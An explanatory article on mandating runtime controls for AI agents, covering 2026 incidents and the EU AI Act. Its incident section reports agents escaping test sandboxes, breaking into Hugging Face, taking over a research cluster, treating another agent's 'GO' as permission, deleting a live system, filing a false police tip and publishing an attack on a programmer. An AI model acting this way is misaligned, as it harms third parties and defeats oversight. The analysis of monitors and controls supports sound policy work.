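# Should AI Regulation Mandate Runtime Controls for Autonomous Agents?

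## What is a runtime control, and what would mandating one mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human supervision, using tools to take a series of actions such as searching files, running code, sending email or moving money. A runtime control is a measure that limits, checks, records or stops an agent's actions while it is operating, such as a spending limit or a switch that halts it. Many companies use such controls by choice, and lawmakers are now deciding whether to require them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

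The law has no settled definition of an agent. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has no separate category for agents but covers them under its general rules for AI systems and models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also found no consensus on a definition. Its voluntary guide for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), instead lists what agents usually have in common: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

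### How an agent works

An agent runs as a loop between a language model and the ordinary software around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

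The model only produces text that describes an action, and other software then carries the action out. Many runtime controls operate between these two steps.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay supplier invoices, and an accounts employee tells it to pay everything due this week. The model requests the list of open invoices, and a tool fetches it. The model picks out a €4,200 bill from a steel supplier, requests the matching purchase order, compares the two and proposes a payment. The banking tool sends the money. The software adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model moves on to the next invoice. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent given the same task may take different steps on different runs, and reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

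The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use a system in their work. The software company that sells the invoice agent is a provider, and the manufacturer is the deployer. If the agent runs on another company's language model, that company is also a provider. This distinction matters because no single party can operate every control. The manufacturer knows which suppliers are real and what a normal bill looks like, but it cannot switch off the underlying model. The model's provider can switch it off but doesn't know the manufacturer's suppliers or usual bills.

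### Where each control acts

The first type of runtime control is a permission limit, which sets the tools and data an agent can reach. The invoice agent might be allowed to read invoices and submit payments, but not to add suppliers or change their bank details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario without such limits. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An intruder who takes over one minor connected tool inherits the agent's powers and can approve payments, while the records look legitimate. The agencies recommend granting the minimum access each task needs and verifying authorisation at each request.

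Permission limits are strict, but they usually don't account for what the agent has already done. An action gate can take that history into account. It sits between the model's proposal and the tool, and it allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. Microsoft lists several points in the loop where its Agent Control Specification can apply a rule, including before and after each call to the model. An action gate belongs just before a tool call, where the rule can inspect the tool's name and the details of the request. For the invoice agent, the gate might allow a payment under €5,000 that matches a purchase order, hold a larger one for the finance manager, and block any payment to an unknown account.

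Kaptein and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Each rule is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ). Its inputs are the agent's identity A, the path P of steps so far, the proposed action s* and a shared record Σ of what other agents have done. Its output is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break the rule. The gate then combines all the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

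This score is meant to be the chance that the action breaks at least one rule. If a payment has a 0.1 chance of breaking one rule and a 0.2 chance of breaking another, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. The formula holds only if the risks are independent, which two checks on the same bank account would not be. An ordinary permission limit is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The other inputs matter when the danger comes from a combination of circumstances. A payment to a known supplier is routine, but if another agent changed that supplier's bank details an hour ago, someone should check it by phone. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and no experiments, and they acknowledge that a gate that blocks every action would prevent all violations but also all work.

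Human approval is the most familiar setting for a gate and the hardest to scale. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for approval, but it considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, because reviewers tire of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. Companies therefore require approval only for some actions. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets its agent resolve about 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's fix in another 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

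Spending and rate limits catch harm that builds up over many actions. An agent stuck in a repeating error could pay the same €400 bill fifty times, and a gate that checked only the size of each payment would approve them all. A daily ceiling on total spending would stop the repeated payments. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, told IMDA that it sets a similar ceiling for its payroll agent. Before each monthly cycle, the company declares a maximum total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. A secure area of the hardware checks every action against this limit, and blocks and logs any that would exceed it.

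Monitoring tracks the agent's actions as it works and raises an alert or pauses the agent when something looks wrong, such as a burst of payments by the invoice agent at three in the morning. Logs record each step. They do not prevent mistakes by themselves, but without them the manufacturer could not work out which payments were mistaken or why. Both are limited in practice because agents act faster than people can watch, and long runs generate so much data that the useful information is hard to find.

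Suspension and shutdown interrupt the loop from outside. Suspension pauses an agent or an account, with the option of resuming. Shutdown ends the operation. The finance manager might shut down one invoice agent, or the model's provider might shut down the model and every agent that relies on it. If a shutdown or suspension comes halfway through a batch, after the bank has sent a payment but before the ledger has recorded it, a careless restart could pay the supplier twice. A good shutdown therefore aims for a safe state, in which the stopped system causes no further harm.

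Rollback reverses what the agent has done or restores an earlier version of the system. It works well for correcting a ledger entry but badly for recovering money that has left the account, which may come back only if the recipient cooperates. A gate can stop a payment before the money leaves, so a law that treated the two controls as equivalent would overestimate how well rollback protects payments.

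The same functions appear in robotics. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a governance layer that combines policy checks, monitoring, interruption, rollback, human approval and logging.

### Training, testing and incident reports

Training changes what a model tends to propose, but it does not block a proposed action. Instructions in the prompt have the same weakness, even though the model reads them at runtime. An agent told to ask before paying more than €5,000 will probably ask, but nothing stops the payment if it does not. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the check and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without passing the check. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to instructions for higher-risk actions. The distinction matters legally because a statute that only required agents to "seek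 approval" might let a company comply by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Testing before release samples an agent's behaviour under conditions that the testers choose. It can reveal that the invoice agent misreads foreign currencies, which lets the provider fix the fault, but it cannot cover every sequence of steps that the agent will later take. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that existing evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Incident reports help regulators and other companies learn from a failure, but only after the money has gone. Runtime controls depend on both testing and incident reports, since testing shows whether a gate works and past incidents show where to put one.

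### Five things a mandate can mean

Governments can recommend every control described above without requiring any of them, and the Singaporean framework and the cyber agencies' joint guidance do roughly that. "Mandate" implies something stronger, but people use the word for at least five different legal arrangements.

| Form of mandate | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Could the company use a different control? |
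|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a named control | Every payment above a set sum must wait for a person's approval | No |
| Duty to achieve a result | The company must prevent unauthorised payments by any means it likes | Yes |
| Duty to follow one's own published policy | The company must publish its rules for the agent and keep to them | Yes, by writing different rules |
| Duty to disclose | The company must tell suppliers that they are dealing with an agent, or report serious errors | The duty demands no control |
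| Public power to order a shutdown | An authority may order the agent, or the model behind it, to stop | Not after an order to stop, but the power alone demands no control in advance |

A non-negotiable requirement is a control that the law requires in every covered case and that a company may not replace with another measure. Of the five, only the duty to have a named control creates such a requirement. The others may be just as binding and carry fines just as large, but they require an outcome, a promise, a piece of information or obedience to an order.

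Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* makes a related distinction between principles, which state what an AI system must achieve, and the controls that put them into practice. Safety is a principle, and a kill switch or a rate limiter is a control that implements it. A legislature can write rules at either level, and the EU AI Act does both. Its ban on harmful manipulation specifies an outcome, and the European Commission notes that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design, without prescribing which. The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, which comes much closer to specifying the control.

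A duty to follow one's own policy makes a developer's safety framework legally binding. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The strength of the duty depends on what the developer promised and how easily it can revise the promise. Disclosure duties rely on customers, investors or regulators to react to what they learn, and don't restrict conduct directly. One example is the AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content.

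One law can combine several forms of mandate. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to have named controls that can stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. That power depends on the required controls, because a company cannot obey an order it has no technical means to carry out.

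Small differences in drafting determine what is mandatory. The announcement from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down powerful systems. In the bill's text, throttling appears only among the measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. It also matters who bears the duty. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a company using an outside agent service may receive logs but have no way to intercept actions. If a law required such a deployer to install an action gate, only the provider could supply it.

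People disagree about whether the law should impose non-negotiable requirements at all. Supporters start from what agents now do. CFO Dive quoted Lieu on the move from AI that answers questions to "AI that takes actions", including financial transactions, and Moran argued in an article that Ted Lieu's office (2026) posted that people must keep the capability to control the technology they build. If that capability is essential, the argument goes, a company should not be free to drop it when it becomes costly. Doubters worry that stopping a system could harm the businesses that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about government orders. Doubters can also point to the cyber agencies' judgement that the relevant standards are immature, which makes it easier for a legislature to write the wrong control into law. The answer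 depends largely on whether lawmakers can already identify controls that work across enough kinds of agent to justify preventing companies from choosing others.

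## What went wrong in recent agent incidents?

Four incidents that came to light in 2026 offer some evidence about which controls matter. Two happened in ordinary use. Amazon's coding agent took down a customer-facing service, and an agent built on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run their own AI agents, published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The other two happened inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff were testing models or using them for internal work.

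### Agents in ordinary use

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. To do so, Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, meaning the servers and settings behind the service. The service was down for 13 hours, including the time taken to notice and repair the fault. This account comes from four people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, The Decoder reports. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* summarises Amazon's reply that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region of mainland China.

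Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. That requirement did not stop the deletion. Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the 13-hour AWS outage. In a public reply on 20 February 2026, quoted by the software company Docker, it blamed "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI". It also called the *Financial Times*'s claim of a second outage, involving another Amazon coding agent, "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. Some employees disagreed, and a senior one told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Fortune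 (2026) reported that internal documents about a later series of outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting about those outages. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon reasonably argues that a careless engineer or a faulty script with the same access could have deleted the same environment. Docker replies that an engineer usually has a colleague nearby to ask "are you sure?", and that Kiro had none. Amazon blames a misconfigured access control, which is a failed permission limit, so even by its own explanation a runtime control failed. AWS says it added safeguards afterwards.

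No company operated the agent in the OpenClaw case, so the main account comes from its target, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), says the project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, because agents were flooding its volunteers with poor contributions. In February 2026 an agent using the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as the software commentator Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched through Shambaugh's earlier contributions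 and built a story of hypocrisy from them. It later posted an apology.

The target could see the attack immediately because the agent posted the link where the target would find it. Stopping the agent was harder because nobody knew whose it was. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's description, relayed in a post archived by Longterm Wiki, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The operator also described switching between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, and the operator did not explain why. It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone, because the evidence includes an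 anonymous statement from the operator, who had the most reason to blame the software.

### Agents inside laboratories

The most serious of the four cases began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. The test ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. The agents could reach one internal service, which they used to install software packages. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out the safeguards it uses in its products.

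The agents got out through flaws in the shared service and used it to exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

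No human told the agents to do this. OpenAI traces their behaviour partly to a test that gave them no good way to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Many agents carried on after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the grader would require more. Others refused to take part. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

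OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A team inside the company noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the shared service, security staff opened an incident and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not begin halting the test runs until an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after an agent first reached the internet. It connected the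 alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

OpenAI's early account was less detailed than its later one. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings in May and June. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the brevity of OpenAI's account with the 23 pages Hugging Face had published by the end of July. OpenAI released a full technical report in August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

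OpenAI has since locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and built more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. This rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants the worst cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill after the breach, and the European Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

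Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour that went unnoticed for longer. Claude models ran commands on a server they should not have touched, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a browsing tool. The models had live internet access, and some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

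Police learned of one incident 81 days after it happened. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the submission was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. They said companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to prevent false information from reaching law enforcement.

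Anthropic says most of the behaviour was persistence, in which a model that could not complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It is changing its training to reduce this. In the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, Dmytro Sizov (2026) adds that the company found the cases in a review begun in July, and that it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

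### Which controls could have helped?

| Incident | Control that could have prevented or shortened it | Was it already in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | A permission limit on deleting live systems, or approval before deletion | Yes, but excess permissions defeated it |
| OpenClaw | Approval before the agent published anything about a named person | Apparently not |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring that pauses a run automatically | OpenAI monitored other work this way, but without automatic pauses, and left this test out |
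| Anthropic's website cases | An action gate on form submissions, or no live internet access | Apparently not for these tasks; Anthropic reviewed samples of evaluations afterwards |

Amazon and OpenAI both had relevant controls, but these failed to cover the agents involved. A law that only required companies to have an approval step would not have helped Amazon, which already had one. The law would also have had to prohibit agents from using their operator's access to bypass that step. OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the agent involved in its incident. Where the law requires a control to operate therefore matters as much as which control it requires.

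OpenAI has tried to estimate what its missing safeguards would have done. In a test built after the breach, running the models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its product safeguards would have blocked a separate set of break-ins by its models. The safeguards would plausibly have helped, but each company was assessing its own product after the event, and OpenAI's investigators had refined their monitors knowing what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The staff who received the alert of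 27 June let the test continue, so the new 30-minute rule is at least as important as the extra monitoring.

A test meant to show what a model can do without safeguards can still have controls at its edge. These interfere with the test much less than safeguards that make the model refuse the task, because they leave it free to attack its assigned target and intervene only when it goes elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a control of this kind, which the company added in August after its earlier break-ins. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, an automated check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

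Even that check might not have stopped the false murder tip. The model had permission to browse, and submitting a form looks much like any other step on a web page. To stop it, a gate would have needed a rule about the action itself, such as holding any submission to a public authority until a person approved it. The approval would also have to come from outside the group of agents, because one agent at OpenAI accepted another's "GO" as authorisation.

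A rule that only required operators to have a shutdown switch would probably not have prevented any of the four incidents. OpenAI could have halted its test in June, and OpenClaw's operator could have turned the agent off on the first day. The false tip was sent in a single submission, too quickly for anyone to interrupt. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have brought the service back, though a faster way to restore the environment would have shortened the outage. Shutdown would have been most useful at OpenAI, if staff had had clear rules for when to use it.

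A mandate that covered only the agents companies offer to customers would have missed both laboratory cases, including the one that did the most damage.

### How common are such failures?

Four incidents show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Estimating a rate requires a count of all the runs in which something could have gone wrong, and the result depends heavily on which runs are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the most detailed attempt. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or roughly one per 47,000 transcripts. A fourth turned up in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which puts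 the rate at one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because it includes a great deal of work in which a break-in was never likely. Neither rate counts the milder cases that Anthropic disclosed in October.

How incidents become public further skews the record. The Kiro outage became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper, and the OpenClaw attack because its target wrote about it. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A company that never searches its records will report nothing and may look safer than one that does.

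Public trackers have these gaps too. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists 16 reports for one break-in by a Claude model during a test. Another entry covers at least 10,000 harmful chatbots but is based on one report. Counting entries or reports would therefore measure press attention more than harm.

The four cases also don't show whether agents are more dangerous in laboratories than in ordinary use. Laboratories run models with safeguards removed, on tasks that reward persistence, so they may well see more failures per run. But OpenAI and Anthropic also keep transcripts and have staff to search them, while someone running OpenClaw at home has little reason to check the logs, let alone publish them.

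## What does the EU AI Act require of agents in use?

The EU AI Act provides for a stop function, automatic logs and a duty to suspend a dangerous system, but nearly all of these runtime duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These systems face the Act's strictest rules because of their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. The Act sets almost no runtime duties for other agents, however much they can do on their own. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

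Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment before sale. A system also qualifies if its provider intends it for a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Neither route depends on how independently the system acts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that this classification is the main way a system becomes subject to the Act's most demanding requirements, and that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

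### What the five articles require

Suppose the manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices buys another to help it hire. The recruitment agent reads applications, ranks candidates, books interviews and emails rejections. The European Commission classes such ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can overrule them, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. It exempts tools that only schedule interviews, because it considers scheduling a narrow procedural task.

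Describing the agent as a set of small tasks would probably not qualify it for that exemption. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify agents as high-risk if they coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, says that a system in one of the listed areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

Five articles of the Act then govern most of what happens while the agent runs. The first, *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the agent before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. It must also revise its analysis as it receives evidence from customers.

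Article 9 requires the provider to analyse risks and document its conclusions, but leaves it some choice over controls. The provider must design risks out "as far as technically feasible" and add controls for the rest "where appropriate". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no limit. For the recruitment agent, the provider might conclude that a person must approve each rejection before the email goes out, or that a weekly review is enough. Article 9 does not itself require an action gate, though a regulator could challenge a weak conclusion.

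Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, with no exception for cost or difficulty. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. They need only give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the amount of detail can vary. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it.

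For the recruitment agent, one provider might log every tool call and another only the final rankings. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full record of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what. A log might show that a recruiter approved forty rejections, but not whether the recruiter knew they could refuse.

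The stop function appears in Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This is the only place in the five articles where a system's autonomy expressly affects its provider's duties, and it implies that an agent needs stronger oversight than a tool that only gives advice.

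Under Article 14, the people overseeing an agent must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to trust the agent too much, and to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Providers must enable people to do each of these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so the stop function is not an absolute requirement. A provider might argue that a program that only scores essays does not need a stop button, because a teacher can ignore the score. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent that sends hundreds of emails. The provider can also leave some measures to the deployer, as long as it identifies them before the system goes on the market.

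Article 14 contains one true action gate. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement is nearly non-negotiable, although lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The Act has no equivalent rule for a recruitment agent's rejections.

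Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the agent's accuracy in its instructions. The agent must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Technical solutions "may include" backup and fail-safe plans, but these are optional. The security duty is firmer, because the agent must be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its output. The provider therefore could not ignore applicants who hide instructions to the agent in their CVs, though its technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

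Article 26 sets out the manufacturer's own duties. The manufacturer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must use the agent according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The manufacturer must also suspend the agent if it has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If a recruiter noticed that the agent had ranked almost every applicant over 55 near the bottom, the manufacturer would not have to prove discrimination before the duty to suspend applied.

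That duty depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Article 26 requires monitoring based on the provider's instructions, but the deployer can organise its own staff. If the instructions suggested a monthly check, the agent could reject many older applicants before anyone looked. The article does not require the agent to pause automatically when its rankings become suspicious, which matters because people may not act on a warning, as happened at OpenAI.

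### The same agent in two jobs

Suppose the same software company sells a second version of the agent, built on the same model, for maintaining servers. The manufacturer lets it install updates, restart services and delete old files. This agent would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a mistake could halt production within seconds, while the recruitment agent's mistakes would usually take longer to do harm.

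The nearest listed purpose is critical infrastructure, which covers AI used as a safety component in digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies, for example, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre as high-risk. It excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, because they improve the service without having a direct safety function. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines focus on whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An agent that updates a manufacturer's servers does not provide that protection.

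*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) divides the nine kinds of agent it surveys in the same way. It classes recruitment agents as high-risk but lists only transparency rules and product-security law for coding and server agents. It also places invoice-processing agents outside the high-risk class, unless they assess creditworthiness.

| Question | Screening job applicants | Maintaining the company's servers |
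|---|---|---|
| Is the agent high-risk? | Yes, because it ranks candidates | Normally no |
| Must the provider manage its risks and build in logs, human oversight and robustness? | Yes, under Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 | No |
| Must the manufacturer supervise it and suspend it if a risk appears? | Yes, under Article 26 | No |
| How long must the manufacturer keep logs? | At least six months | The Act sets no period |
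| Who must be told about the AI? | Applicants, among others | People who interact with it, where the transparency rules apply |
| When do these duties start? | 2 December 2027 | Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 |

It would be sensible for the manufacturer to give the server agent a stop button, but the Act leaves that decision to the manufacturer and its supplier. This is partly reasonable, because a company has every reason to protect its own servers, while a rejected applicant cannot protect themselves from a biased ranking. The reasoning is weaker when other people depend on those servers. If the agent managed the computers behind a city's water-pressure sensors, it would be less clear whether the Act left the decision to the company, because the Commission treats the sensors themselves as safety components.

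The high-risk rules would probably not have covered any of the four incidents that came to light in 2026, even if the rules had been in force and the incidents had happened in Europe. Kiro was changing a cloud service, which resembles the Commission's examples of systems without a direct safety function. Neither writing a blog post about a programmer nor filling in web forms is a listed purpose.

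The Act also has exemptions relevant to the other two settings, private use and laboratories. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that deployers' duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. This exemption might have covered the anonymous operator of the OpenClaw agent. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. How far the research exemption protects a laboratory whose agents escape onto the internet matters more for the separate rules on models.

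Many agents are general assistants that customers can use for recruitment, managing servers or other tasks. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning recruitment in these materials.

The draft guidelines make that harder. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the contract and the instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the provider excluded nothing, the whole product could become high-risk, and the manufacturer's server agent might then come with a stop function that the Act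 would not require for a server agent alone.

If the provider had properly excluded recruitment and the manufacturer used the assistant to rank applicants anyway, responsibility would move to the manufacturer. Gardhouse and colleagues point to the amended Article 25, under which a company that changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The manufacturer would then have to meet Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 itself. The original provider would normally have to share technical documents, known limitations and access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. In that case, the manufacturer might lack the technical access it needs to comply.

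### When the duties start

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the rules for the eight listed areas were originally due to start. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in those areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the European Commission's guidance on agents both give these dates.

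Some agents may stay exempt for longer. The regulator AKOS explains that the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design has changed significantly since then. AKOS was writing about the old date, but Cuatrecasas reports that the amendment kept this grace period and clarified its scope. A company that sold its recruitment agent in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for a time, but it would struggle to argue that the design was unchanged once it had replaced the underlying language model.

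The delay also gives European standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law treats compliance with them as fulfilling the Act's requirements. In practice, the standards may determine what "appropriate" and "proportionate" mean for a particular agent. A standard could, for example, require an agent to wait for approval before taking an action that cannot be undone.

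By October 2026, one standard had been officially listed. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not specify what a stop button should do.

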